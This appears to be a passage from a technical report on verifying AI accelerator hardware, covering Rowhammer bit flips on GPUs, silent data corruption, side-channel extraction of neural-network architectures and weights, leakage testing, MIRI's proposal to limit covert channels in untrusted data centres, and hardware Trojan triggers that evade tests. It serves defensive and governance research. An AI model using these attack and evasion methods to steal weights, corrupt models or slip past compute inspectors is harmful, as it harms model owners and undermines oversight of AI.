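Designers check the layout for these effects, beginning with parasitic extraction, in which software calculates the resistance and capacitance of each wire from its shape and surroundings. Timing analysis then accounts for neighbouring wires that might slow a signal by switching at about the same time. Signal-integrity analysis estimates how much crosstalk will disturb each wire and whether the next gate will pass the disturbance on. To check the power supply, designers assign a current to each block and simulate the voltage across the grid. They can fix problems by moving wires apart, changing their width or layer, or putting a grounded wire between them as a shield.

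A chip has too many wires to simulate them all in full physical detail, so the software uses simplified models. The model by Becer, Blaauw and colleagues includes the gates that drive the two wires, the resistance and capacitance along each wire, and where the wires run close together. The results are approximate, but a designer can cover small errors with a slightly larger margin. For example, a 10% error in an estimate of 0.225 volts would be about 0.02 volts.

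Omissions are harder to deal with, because extra margin covers an effect missing from the model, such as heat from a neighbouring die, only by luck. Engineers also analyse only a limited set of voltages and temperatures. The power simulation assumes a level of activity, and the accelerator's owner may run programs that did not exist when the designers chose that level. The accelerator's designer may also have no model of how the cells in another company's memory disturb each other.

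### Rowhammer and GPU memory

The main memory of a GPU is DRAM, in which each cell stores a bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row of cells every few tens of milliseconds. Reading any data requires activating a whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program activates one row often enough between refreshes, bits can flip in neighbouring rows that the program never accessed, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers had known of it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade before anyone demonstrated it on a discrete GPU.

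Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, gave the first demonstration. They tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They spent about 30 hours on each of four banks (independently operated sections of the memory) and found eight flipped bits, with at least one in each bank. The most sensitive bit took about 12,300 activations of a nearby row between refreshes to flip.

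Only eight bits in the 48 gigabytes of memory were vulnerable, but flipping one was enough to ruin a neural network. Lin and colleagues stored the parameters of five image classifiers where the vulnerable bits were. A single flip reduced the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet50, from 80.26% to 0.08%. The parameters were 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which five bits form an exponent that sets the number's scale. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 typically multiplies the number by 65,536, so a parameter of 0.01 becomes about 655. Of the four flips tested, two hit this bit and destroyed the accuracy of all five classifiers, while the other two hit less important bits and made almost no difference. The accuracies after the flips are the worst of 50 attempts for each flip and classifier, though eight attempts were usually enough.

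The position of the bit matters for language models too. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) examines the intermediate values that a language model keeps for text it has already processed. These values are stored in a different 16-bit format with eight exponent bits. Flips in 13 of the 16 positions had collapse rates below 1%. Random flips would therefore often do little visible damage and be easy to miss.

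Error-correcting code (ECC) memory offers some protection because it stores extra check bits with the data, which let the hardware correct one flipped bit in a small group and detect two. All eight flips on the A6000 were isolated, so ECC would have corrected them. Lin and colleagues had switched it off, as many owners do, because it uses about 6.5% of the memory and slowed their machine-learning tests by 3% to 10%. The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA responded by urging customers to switch it on.

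### What the 2026 results changed

Two attacks from 2026 suggest that the problem is much more serious than those eight flips indicated. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how attackers can do more than spoil a model by using flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. This gives them access to other programs' data and control of the whole system, though the attack still needed ECC to be off. GeForge gave similar access and caused 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, according to *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026).

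The second test, reported by Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) in *GPUThor*, was much stronger. They examined four workstation cards with ECC off and found between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. They also ran the 2025 method on the same cards. On four banks of an A6000, it yielded 22 flips, while the new method yielded 57,247.

Most of this difference comes from the activation counts. The 2025 method activated each chosen row about 16,000 times between refreshes, not much more than the 12,300 needed to flip the most sensitive bit. The new method reached up to 110,000. Most of these cells were presumably already vulnerable, but the earlier test had not disturbed them enough.

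With so many flips, some fall too close together for ECC to correct. NVIDIA doesn't publish its ECC code, but Lin and colleagues inferred that it protects data in groups of 16 bytes. With ECC on, their tests of four A6000 memory banks produced 94 errors that the hardware could detect but not correct. These errors occurred about once an hour, and each forced a GPU reset.

They also found one group with three flipped bits, which produced the same check result as a single flip somewhere else. The hardware therefore "corrected" a fourth bit that had been right and counted the event as a successful repair, so an operator who looked only at the error log would have thought that ECC had worked. Lin and colleagues used this error to take control of the host computer with ECC on. They did the same with some of the detected errors, because programs could keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds,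 but only when a further protection on the host was off.

NVIDIA has since changed its advice. Its August guidance, relayed by the research-computing consortium OSG (2026), says customers should still enable ECC but not treat it as a complete defence. NVIDIA also recommends restricting which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach, and monitoring ECC errors, unexpected resets and the replacement of faulty memory rows. Monitoring should help, although Lin and colleagues found that the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

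None of the four cards is a data-centre accelerator of the kind used to train large models. Those accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked inside the GPU's package, and *GPUBreach* notes that nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3. The 2025 tests found no flips on an A100, which has HBM2e. The 2026 tests found none on an A30, which has HBM2, or on several newer cards with GDDR memory. Lin and colleagues suggest that these cards may have different defences or may not be vulnerable. HBM2e also has error correction inside the memory chips, which can hide single flips from a tester.

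This is somewhat reassuring, but I wouldn't rely on it much yet, because the A6000 had looked nearly immune a year earlier and the 2026 tests covered only one gigabyte on each of the other cards. NVIDIA's notice, as *GPUBreach* reports it, suggests that several generations may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell, which are used in data centres.

### Silent data corruption from faulty parts

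A chip can also produce wrong answers without a coupling, for example because a transistor barely met its specification when new or has slowed with age. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a symptom of hardware faults in which a processor produces wrong results without any sign from the hardware.

Large training runs provide some evidence of how common silent data corruption is in accelerators. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* cites figures from the training of Llama 3 on up to 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, where silent corruption caused 1.4% of unexpected GPU interruptions. Engineers training Google's Gemini reported cases every week or two. Both figures cover only corruption that was noticed, and the 1.4% is a share of interruptions, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular calculation was wrong. The better-known fleet studies by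 Google, Meta and Alibaba concern CPUs.

Other work introduces faults deliberately. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* reports injecting faults into a gate-level model of a data-centre GPU over three million simulator-hours. The resulting errors often affected several bits at once and were correlated across threads that run in step. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected intermittent faults while training language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU. The damage depended on which bit changed and which stage of the computation was running, and some faults seriously disturbed training. Fault-injection experiments like these can't measure how often real chips develop faults.

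Faulty parts and couplings call for different checks. A damaged chip differs from others of the same model, so repeating a calculation on a second chip will usually expose the error. But a coupling may exist in every chip of that design. If both chips run the same work in the same arrangement, crosstalk or droop could cause the same error in both, and the answers would match despite being wrong. The owner has a better chance of finding such an error by changing the arrangement, for example by leaving the neighbouring units idle on one chip and keeping them busy on the other.

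The two causes can also combine. An ageing transistor leaves less timing margin, so a droop that was harmless when the chip was new may start to cause errors. Replacing the chip would stop the errors, even though the droop comes from the design.

### What a passed stress test shows

After a chip is manufactured, engineers look for couplings by running calculations with known answers while they raise the temperature, lower the voltage, speed up the clock, and vary the data and the order of memory accesses. If an error appears only while a neighbouring block is busy, a coupling is the likely cause.

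A pass means that this chip produced no error the test could detect, under the conditions and patterns tried. If the test resembles ordinary use, a pass also puts an upper limit on the error rate. For example, if a chip runs for 3,000 hours without an error, and errors occur at random and at a steady rate, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours. In general, the 95% limit is about 3 divided by the number of error-free hours.

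That limit doesn't apply to an attacker, who can choose a pattern that the tester never tried. In the 2025 tests on the A6000, for example, patterns that used 8, 12 or 16 rows of memory produced no flips, so a tester who tried only those would have passed the card.

Testing every pattern is impossible, and testing even one family of patterns takes a long time. Lin and colleagues tested four of the A6000's memory banks, at 24 hours per bank. Their figures imply eight banks per gigabyte, or 384 on the card, so testing the whole memory one bank at a time would take more than a year. The result would cover only one card and four patterns of stored data.

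## Side channels: how leakage is defined, measured and bounded

A chip can compute every answer correctly and still reveal what it is computing. For example, the multiply-accumulate unit leaks information about the weight w if its supply current varies with w. Engineers call this kind of unintended signal a side channel.

Whether a side channel exists depends on the secret, the observer and what the observer can measure. An accelerator's response time may reveal nothing about a model's weights to a customer who sends it requests, while its magnetic field reveals a good deal to someone holding a probe over the chip. Even if neither of them could learn the weights, the chip's power draw might still reveal to the electricity supplier when it is busy. The claim that a chip has no side channels can't be tested until somebody specifies all three.

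A covert channel uses the same physics as an ordinary side channel but has a cooperating sender. For example, a program that can read a secret might alternate between heavy and light work so that a receiver can read ones and zeros in the supply current. The sender can choose the signal that gets through best, whereas an ordinary side channel carries only what the circuit leaks unintentionally.

A fault changes the computation, as when Rowhammer flips a bit. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) counts voltage and clock manipulation as "active" side-channel attacks when an attacker uses them to extract information. Limiting the term "side channel" to passive observation is more useful for verification, because checking a computation's results can expose a fault but not an eavesdropper.

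### Why power, emissions and timing depend on data

Every wire on a chip has some capacitance C. When a gate raises the wire from 0 to the supply voltage V, it draws C·V² of energy from the supply, which is about 0.56 femtojoules for one femtofarad at 0.75 volts. A wire that keeps its old value draws almost nothing. The energy used in a clock cycle therefore depends on how many wires change, which depends on the data.

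Attackers use two simple models of this dependence. The Hamming distance is the number of bits that change when a new value replaces an old one, and it suits a register that the chip overwrites. The Hamming weight is the number of ones in the new value, and it often suits a shared bus. If a register changes from 0110 to 0111, the Hamming distance is 1 and the Hamming weight is 3.

Changing currents also create magnetic fields, which a small coil near the chip can pick up. A probe on the supply cable measures the current drawn by the whole chip, but a coil held over one block picks up mostly that block's field.

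Timing also depends on data for other reasons. Programs that share a cache can push each other's data out of it, so one program can tell from a slow read that another has used the same part of the cache. Some accelerators skip multiplications by zero and finish sooner when there are many zeros. Mohammadi and colleagues describe one attack that predicted a network's answers from this skipping, and another that recovered a network's structure from delays when a shared GPU switched between programs. But Lee and colleagues point out that most accelerators follow a fixed schedule, so their timing tends to reveal only coarse facts, such as how many cycles a layer takes. Designers can sometimes prove from RTL that timing doesn't depend on a secret, because RTL specifies what happens in each clock cycle, but it doesn't describe currents or magnetic fields.

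### How many bits a measurement reveals

Suppose a secret weight has two bits, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally likely. An observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, then takes a power measurement that gives the exact number of ones. A reading of 0 or 2 identifies the weight. A reading of 1, which occurs half the time, leaves two possibilities, or 1 bit of uncertainty. On average 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain, so the measurement reveals 1.5 bits.

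This quantity is the mutual information between the secret S and the observation O:

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the secret S before the measurement, and H(S | O) is the average uncertainty left after observing O. For an 8-bit weight, knowing how many bits are ones reveals about 2.5 of the 8 bits of information.

Real measurements are noisy and reveal far less, but attackers can repeat them. Averaging N recordings reduces random noise by a factor of √N. Attackers can also vary the known input a, which changes the number of ones in a·w + c, so each new input rules out different candidates for w. Keeping the leak per multiplication very small therefore does little to protect a weight that the accelerator uses millions of times.

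Channel capacity is the largest mutual information a sender could achieve by choosing how often to send each value. In the two-bit example, a sender would produce readings of 0, 1 and 2 equally often instead of letting 1 come up half the time. Each measurement would then carry log₂3, or about 1.58, bits. Capacity is an upper limit on what this observable can reveal, whether the leak is accidental or deliberate.

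### What researchers have recovered from real accelerators

The Google Edge TPU is a small accelerator that uses about 2 watts at full speed. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered the architecture of neural networks running on it, meaning the type and size of every layer but not the weights. They needed physical access and the ability to run their own networks on the same device. They took the fan and heat sink off a development board and scanned the chip's surface in a 10-by-10 grid with an electromagnetic probe on a motorised table. They then used an oscilloscope to record the signal at the point where it was strongest at the chip's 500 MHz clock frequency.

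The attack works through the network one layer at a time. The attacker runs a layer's 5,530 possible configurations on the device, records one trace (the signal over time) for each, and picks the configuration whose trace best matches the victim's. This takes about three hours per layer, or a month for the largest network tested, which had 242 layers. Accuracy averaged 99.91% over 18 networks. In one of the few errors, the attack read a layer of 965 nodes as having 963.

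That figure assumes that when a layer combines the outputs of two earlier layers, the attacker correctly guesses which two. Such layers appear in 17 of the 18 networks. Kurian and colleagues found a way to identify the inputs of layers that add two outputs together, but it involves setting weights in the victim's network to zero, and they did not show how an attacker could do that. The method failed for layers that join two outputs end to end.

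In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used the same chip's electromagnetic emissions to recover a different secret, a network's inputs.

Weights are harder to extract than architecture because there are so many of them. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) extracted some weights from NVIDIA's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. They assumed that the attacker knew the network's architecture, had an identical board to practise on and could open the victim's device. They replaced the heat sinks with an external fan, placed a probe between capacitors near the chip and recorded 10 billion samples per second.

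Their attack exploits the fact that the chip adds up products in steps:

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j · x_j

Here x_j is a known input, w_j is the secret weight and s_j is the running sum. For every plausible value of w_j, the attacker calculates the sum it would produce and predicts how many bits of the register would flip, repeating this over many random inputs. The value whose predictions correlate best with the measured signal is normally the correct weight. The attacker can then attack the next weight in the same way.

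Horvath and colleagues extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image classifier on the Jetson Nano, which used 16-bit weights. Twenty million traces were enough for every parameter attacked, and collecting them took ten days. On the Orin Nano, which used 8-bit weights, they extracted 316 parameters from the first layer with at most 3 million traces. They stopped there because each sum in the later layers depends on four weights at once, which gives 2^32 combinations to try. An attacker who could set three of the four inputs to zero would avoid this search, but nobody had shown that the method works deep inside a network.

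Neither attack recovered a whole model. Each 16-bit weight took about six minutes of calculation, so a million weights would take one machine more than 11 years. But the work divides easily among many machines, and Horvath and colleagues think a well-funded company or state could do it.

### How far these devices are from a data-centre chip

A GPU consists largely of repeated blocks called streaming multiprocessors. The Jetson Nano has one, the Orin Nano has eight and NVIDIA's Rubin has 224. With more blocks, the probe picks up more unrelated switching. An attacker would probably have to scan each block, perhaps with several probes at once. A large GPU also soon overheats without its heat sink.

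Data centres also process many requests together in a batch, which might hide individual calculations. When Horvath and colleagues increased the batch size on the Orin Nano from 1 to 16, the number of traces needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000. But the small chip could not run most of the additional threads simultaneously, so the result is weak evidence about chips that can.

*Energon* (2025) noted that few published side-channel experiments covered recent generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Work from 2026 has narrowed this gap in two ways.

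In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from Tensor Cores, the matrix units that do most of the arithmetic in large models. They predicted the combined switching of 32 threads that run in step, whereas the earlier attack modelled only one thread. Using chosen inputs on an Orin Nano, they recovered all 288 weights of a small network's first layer. *Kraken* gives both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of traces. *BarraCUDA* also reports an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on this board, so *Kraken*'s advance is more in attacking a harder target than in reducing the number of traces. For one weight, combining three signals from the same traces reduced the number to just over 10,000.

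The same team then tested a desktop GPU, the RTX 4090, from 100 centimetres away through a sheet of glass while it ran a language model with about a billion parameters. In each of three matrices, the team assumed it knew seven weights and looked for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting this leak is not yet practical, partly because an attacker can't freely choose the numbers that enter a language model's first layer.

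The other advance concerns chip size. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU. They used 930 five-second recordings to train a classifier that distinguishes AI training, AI inference and other work. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. AI training stood out mainly because the step that updates the model's parameters is quieter than the rest. Most of the useful signal lay below 20 kHz, so the method doesn't need a fast oscilloscope.

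Sorting a recording into one of three categories yields at most 1.58 bits, far less than a set of weights contains. An inspector could still use those bits to check whether a data centre was doing what its owner had declared. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one GPU, so the accuracy on other GPUs is uncertain.

None of these experiments extracted weights from a data-centre accelerator, but the targets have grown steadily larger since 2023, and a chip's owner would be unwise to rely on size alone for protection.

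### Testing a chip for leakage

Test vector leakage assessment (TVLA) is a quicker way to find out whether a chip leaks than carrying out a full attack, because it checks only whether the measurements change at all when the secret changes. An engineer tests one weight in four steps.

1. Record a "fixed" group of traces in which the weight always has the same value.
2. Record a "random" group in which the weight takes a new random value each time. Keep the inputs and all other weights the same in both groups.
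3. At every point in time, compare the average signal of the two groups using Welch's t statistic.
4. Mark every point where t is above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a possible leak.

Welch's statistic divides the difference between the averages by the amount of variation to expect from noise:

t = (m_F − m_R) / √(s_F²/n_F + s_R²/n_R)

Here m is a group's average, s² its variance and n its number of traces, with F for fixed and R for random.

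The 4.5 threshold is a convention. With many traces and no leak, noise pushes t past it at about one point in 147,000. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to a language model on a Raspberry Pi 5, which uses an ordinary CPU, and each trace contained about 11 million points. If the points were independent, about 76 would cross the threshold by chance. Neighbouring points aren't independent, so the true number is hard to calculate, but one isolated crossing in such a trace is weak evidence of a leak. The leak was real in this case, and the team went on to identify with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 words the model had generated.

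A pass is weaker evidence than a clear failure, because t grows with the number of traces. Suppose the secret shifts the average by δ, the noise has a standard deviation of σ and each group contains n traces. Then t is typically about

(δ/σ) · √(n/2)

If the shift δ is 1% of the noise σ, 10,000 traces per group give a t of about 0.7, well below the threshold of 4.5, and the chip passes. With 405,000 traces per group, t reaches 4.5. If the leak were ten times smaller, reaching 4.5 would take about 40 million traces per group. A pass with 100,000 traces per group makes a shift of more than about 3% of the noise unlikely, but only for this weight, this probe position and these operating conditions.

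The test can also miss a large leak because it compares only averages. Suppose the signal depends on the number of ones in an 8-bit weight, and the tester chooses a fixed value with four ones. Random weights also have four ones on average, so the fixed and random groups have the same average however many traces the tester records. Trying several fixed values avoids this problem. Comparing the spread of the two groups, or combining signals from several moments, can detect leaks that don't appear in the average at any single moment.

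Failing a leakage test does not show that anyone could recover the secret. On the Jetson Nano, 30,000 traces were enough to detect that a weight leaked, but extracting weights took up to 20 million. Engineers can use similar comparisons to look for Trojans.

### Limiting a leak without proving it absent

Since no number of traces can show that a leak is zero, it may be more useful to calculate how large it could be. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the capacity of a channel with random noise:

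C = B · log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies available) in hertz, and SNR is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. When signal and noise are equally strong, the channel can carry one bit per second per hertz of bandwidth.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, applies this formula to AI accelerators in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). In the paper's scenario, inspectors distrust the data centre's owner. They monitor the official network links and want to limit how much information could bypass those links.

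Suppose they want to hold a bandwidth of 1 GHz to 1 kilobit per second. The calculation runs backwards from the capacity:

C/B = 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 10⁻⁶

SNR = 2^(10⁻⁶) − 1 ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁷

10 · log₁₀(6.9 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ −62 dB

Decibels (dB) express a ratio of powers, and every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so the signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. The inspectors can reach this ratio by combining methods. A metal enclosure weakens the signal, a jammer adds noise, and sensors force a sender who wants to stay hidden to use little power.

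A capacity limit has an advantage over a passed leakage test because no decoding method can reliably extract information faster than the channel's capacity, whereas more traces or better statistics might turn a pass into a failure. The limit still depends on whether the inspectors' figures for signal and noise are right and whether they included every channel.

MIRI argues that the number of independent physical channels is finite and that inspectors can cover all of them. It calls this "a strong claim" and rightly invites readers to find omissions, since the theorem does not cover channels that nobody has listed. The evolved radio shows how easily people overlook a channel.

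Capacities also add up across the listed channels. The filters MIRI considers for power cables let through frequencies of a few kilohertz. With a 10 kHz band and a signal 20 dB above the noise, one cable could carry about 67 kilobits per second, and the 64 cables of a group of racks could carry 4.3 megabits per second. This would exceed the intended limit several thousand times over, however good the enclosure, so MIRI proposes adding noise to each cable as well as filtering it.

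The enclosure must also keep performing as well as it did when tested. MIRI cites tests in which some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification weakened signals by 100 dB at frequencies between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. Racks of accelerators need openings for air, power and optical fibre, which make this harder to achieve. At such low signal levels, capacity is almost proportional to signal power, so if a badly closed door let through 30 dB more signal, the limit would rise from 1 kilobit per second to 1 megabit per second. To guard against such failures, MIRI proposes security staff, cameras and unannounced inspections, so this part of the argument also depends on people doing their jobs properly.

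Jamming works only if the receiver can't predict the noise and subtract it. MIRI's design gives the inspectors' sensors a copy of the jamming signal so that they can do exactly this and detect whatever remains. MIRI reports that ordinary radios have suppressed a known signal by 39 dB in this way. An attacker who obtained the copy and achieved the same suppression would raise the limit in the example from 1 kilobit per second to about 8 megabits per second. The jammer therefore needs a trustworthy source of random numbers, free of anything like Becker and colleagues' doping Trojan. The noise should also have no pattern, since patterned noise hides less than the formula gives for its power.

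The proposal came out of a three-week research project, and MIRI has not built a prototype. It recommends that somebody build one and try to defeat it before any government relies on the design.

### Which leaks are small enough to tolerate

MIRI would tolerate leakage of a few kilobits per second because attackers could do little at that rate. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters contains 560 billion bits, which would take about three and a half years to send at 5 kilobits per second. MIRI also considers such rates useless for the usual way of training one model across many machines, which requires the machines to constantly exchange large amounts of data. The argument is sound if the aim is to prevent a large secret training run or the theft of a whole model.

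A limit on the leakage rate may not protect short secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a twentieth of a second at the same rate, and in just over four minutes at one bit per second. An attacker who has already copied an encrypted file of the model's weights needs only the key to read them, so a limit that protects 560 billion bits would not protect the owner in that case.

The secret part of a model may be fairly small. Developers often adapt a public model by training a small set of parameters, and Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief would need only those. Leaking ten million 16-bit parameters at 5 kilobits per second would take about nine hours.

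Text requires even less data. The language model that Alhalawani and colleagues studied chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 128,256, so a token carries at most 17 bits. A channel of 5 kilobits per second could carry nearly 300 tokens per second, much faster than anyone can read. Such a channel could copy a user's conversation as it happens, though it would be too slow to secretly serve a large business's customers.

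## Testing and measuring a finished chip

A buyer who wants to keep an accelerator in working order can leave the package closed and either run the chip and check its outputs, or measure its power, timing and emissions while it runs. Both methods are good at finding accidental defects but much worse at finding changes designed to evade them.

### Why production tests miss Trojans

Factories test chips for broken parts using input patterns that software generates from the netlist. For each wire, the software searches for an input that would produce a wrong output if the wire were stuck at 0 or 1. A broken wire usually causes wrong outputs for many inputs, so a modest number of patterns catches most such faults. A Trojan changes the output for very few inputs, and the software can't design a pattern to activate its trigger because the trigger isn't in the netlist.

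Random inputs don't help much either. Suppose a Trojan in an array of multiply-accumulate units waits for eight particular 8-bit weights to arrive one after another. Eight such weights make 64 bits, so a random sequence matches with probability 1 in 2^64, and a tester needs 2^64 tries on average. At a billion tries a second, that takes

2^64 / 10^9 ≈ 1.84 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 585 years

A full year of testing would have about a 1 in 585 chance of activating the trigger, while an attacker who knows the right value needs only one try. Testing a thousand chips in parallel would cut the average time to activate it to seven months, provided that all of them contained the same Trojan, but the attacker could cancel this gain by making the trigger ten bits longer. Testing would activate a 32-bit trigger in only about four seconds.

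Counting bits sometimes overstates a tester's chance of triggering a Trojan. Random inputs would rarely trigger Yang and colleagues' charge-storing Trojan, and could not trigger Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan until an attacker had programmed it.

### Aiming tests at rare conditions

An attacker will probably build the trigger from wires that already exist in the design, preferring those that nearly always carry the same value. A tester who has the netlist can find these wires by simulation and then look for inputs that switch them to their unusual values, instead of guessing which inputs to try.

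*MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) turned this idea into an algorithm. It starts with 100,000 random patterns and ranks them by how many wires each sets to a rare value. It then flips the bits of each pattern one at a time, keeping a flip if it raises that number, and stops when every rare wire has taken its rare value at least N times. The paper mostly uses N = 1,000.

The reason for the repetition is that a trigger usually needs several rare values at once. Suppose it watches four independent wires, which take their rare values with probabilities p₁ to p₄. Out of N random patterns that set the first wire to its rare value, the expected number that also set the other three is

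S = N · p₂ · p₃ · p₄

If each probability is 0.1 and N is 1,000, the trigger fires once on average. If each is 0.01, it fires 0.001 times on average, so the test will almost certainly miss it. MERO improves these odds by preferring patterns that set many rare wires together, but each wire added to the trigger still makes it harder to set off during testing.

Chakraborty and colleagues simulated eight small benchmark circuits with randomly chosen Trojans. They counted a Trojan as detected only if it fired and its effect reached a point where the tester could see it. The figures are averages over the eight circuits.

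| Test patterns | Two-wire triggers fired | Two-wire Trojans detected | Four-wire triggers fired | Four-wire Trojans detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production-style | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

MERO needed about 14,500 test patterns per circuit, 85% fewer than the random set. Production-style patterns, which are designed to find broken wires, detected Trojans poorly.

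These Trojans were fairly easy to trigger, though. A value counted as rare if it occurred in up to 20% of random patterns. A trigger that needed such values on four independent wires, each at the 20% limit, would fire in 0.16% of patterns, or about 160 times in the random set, which helps explain why random testing did nearly as well. The largest circuit had 6,500 nodes, and the method excludes analog triggers.

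### When the attacker expects the tests

An attacker at a factory can choose wires deliberately rather than at random. Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *ATTRITION*, trained a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and reward, to do this. The program searches for wires that almost never take their rare values together but are able to, since otherwise the Trojan would be useless. It doesn't need access to the tester's patterns.

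They compared 100 of these Trojans with 100 random ones in each of eight designs, the largest of which had about 193,000 gates. Every trigger used four wires. The strongest test method they tried was TARMAC (2021), which looks for groups of rare wires that can take their rare values at the same time and generates a test pattern for each group. TARMAC triggered about 86% of the random Trojans but only 25% of the deliberately chosen ones. In one open-source processor, its success rate fell from 99% to 13%. Combining the patterns from all the logic-testing methods raised the average for the deliberately chosen Trojans to 36%.

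MERO triggered only 20% of even the random Trojans, compared with 10% of the chosen ones. The stricter definition of rarity must explain at least part of the difference from its original results. In the processor, for example, a value counted as rare only if it occurred at most 0.01% of the time.

Gohil and colleagues report a 47-fold improvement over random Trojans. That figure is an average of ratios, some of them huge because TARMAC missed almost none of the random Trojans in those designs. The average share of Trojans that escaped is more informative, and it rose from 14% to 75%. They also counted a Trojan as caught once it fired, even if its effect never reached an output, so a real tester would catch fewer.

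The 2022 percentages may not hold, because testers can respond with new patterns. They still show that a detection rate measured on random Trojans is a poor guide to the rate for deliberately chosen ones. An attacker's simplest defence is to add wires to the trigger. With enough wires, TARMAC activated none of the chosen Trojans in the three largest designs.

### Comparing a chip with known good ones

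A Trojan that never activates may still draw a little current, and it adds capacitance to the wires it monitors. A tester might therefore detect it by comparing the chip's physical behaviour with that of a reference chip.

*Trojan Detection Using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir et al., 2007) introduced the fingerprinting approach. A tester takes a few chips from a batch, records a side channel such as power, temperature or electromagnetic emission, and builds a fingerprint that describes the normal signal and how it normally varies between chips. The tester then takes those chips apart to confirm that they are genuine, and uses statistical tests to compare the rest of the batch with the fingerprint. The statistics resemble those of a leakage test, but they compare measurements from different chips instead of different inputs.

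Agrawal and colleagues tested the method in power simulations, not on physical chips, and found Trojans between a thousand and ten thousand times smaller than the main circuit. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (Jin and Makris, 2008) reports that the main circuits performed RSA encryption, the Trojans took up from 1.4% down to 0.01% of the area, and the simulations covered three sets of manufacturing differences. Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding even smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to how engineers design the chips, and NVIDIA's Rubin has far more transistors than that.

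### What repeated measurement cannot remove

Even genuine chips of the same design draw different amounts of power when they run the same program, because their transistors differ slightly in size and doping. Engineers call these differences process variation.

A measurement of one chip therefore contains two kinds of random error. Let σ_chip be the standard deviation of the differences between genuine chips, and σ_noise that of the measurement noise. The noise changes every time, but the chip's own deviation stays the same. If the tester averages n measurements, only the noise shrinks:

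spread of the average = √(σ_chip² + σ_noise²/n)

If a Trojan adds an amount T to the power, it shifts the average by

T / √(σ_chip² + σ_noise²/n)

standard deviations. As n grows, this approaches T/σ_chip and goes no higher.

Suppose chips vary by 5%, the noise is 10%, and the Trojan adds 0.1%, which is about the largest area overhead reported for HAMLOCK. The Trojan shifts a single measurement by 0.009 standard deviations. Averaging a hundred measurements raises the shift to 0.0196, and averaging a million raises it to 0.02. A better oscilloscope can't raise it further, because it doesn't reduce the variation between chips. If the tester sets an alarm level that 1% of genuine chips exceed, about 1.05% of altered chips will exceed it, so the alarm is useless for telling them apart.

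Measuring more chips could give a tester reason to suspect a group as a whole, though not any particular chip in it. With 45,000 genuine chips and 45,000 altered ones, the difference between the two averages would reach three standard errors. However, the two groups would have to match in every other way, and production lines drift by more than 0.1% between batches even without tampering.

The calculation treats a chip's power as a single number, but a recording contains thousands of points, which is how Agrawal and colleagues could find such small Trojans. They used Karhunen–Loève expansion, which splits the recordings into independent patterns and ranks them by how much genuine chips vary in each. Genuine chips may have a standard deviation of 5% in overall power but only 0.02% in some less obvious pattern, so a Trojan that added 0.1% to that pattern would stand out by five standard deviations.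 The tester needs enough reference chips to learn which patterns are stable, and a Trojan whose effect resembles ordinary process variation would still be hard to detect.

### Making the Trojan a larger share of the measurement

The tester can also measure the chip one region at a time. If a region draws 1% of the chip's power, a Trojan that adds 0.1% to the whole chip's power adds 10% to that region's. If regions also vary by 5%, the shift rises from 0.02 to 2 standard deviations. At the earlier alarm level, the test would now catch about 37% of altered chips. But with a hundred regions to check, the tester must raise the alarm level to avoid too many false alarms, so a dependable answer requires a somewhat smaller region or a second kind of measurement.

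*Novel Techniques for High-Sensitivity Hardware Trojan Detection Using Thermal and Power Maps* (Nowroz, Hu and colleagues, 2014) follows this approach by mapping heat and power across the chip, and allows for process variation of 20% to 40%. A large accelerator would pose another problem because its heat sink covers the surface the tester wants to map.

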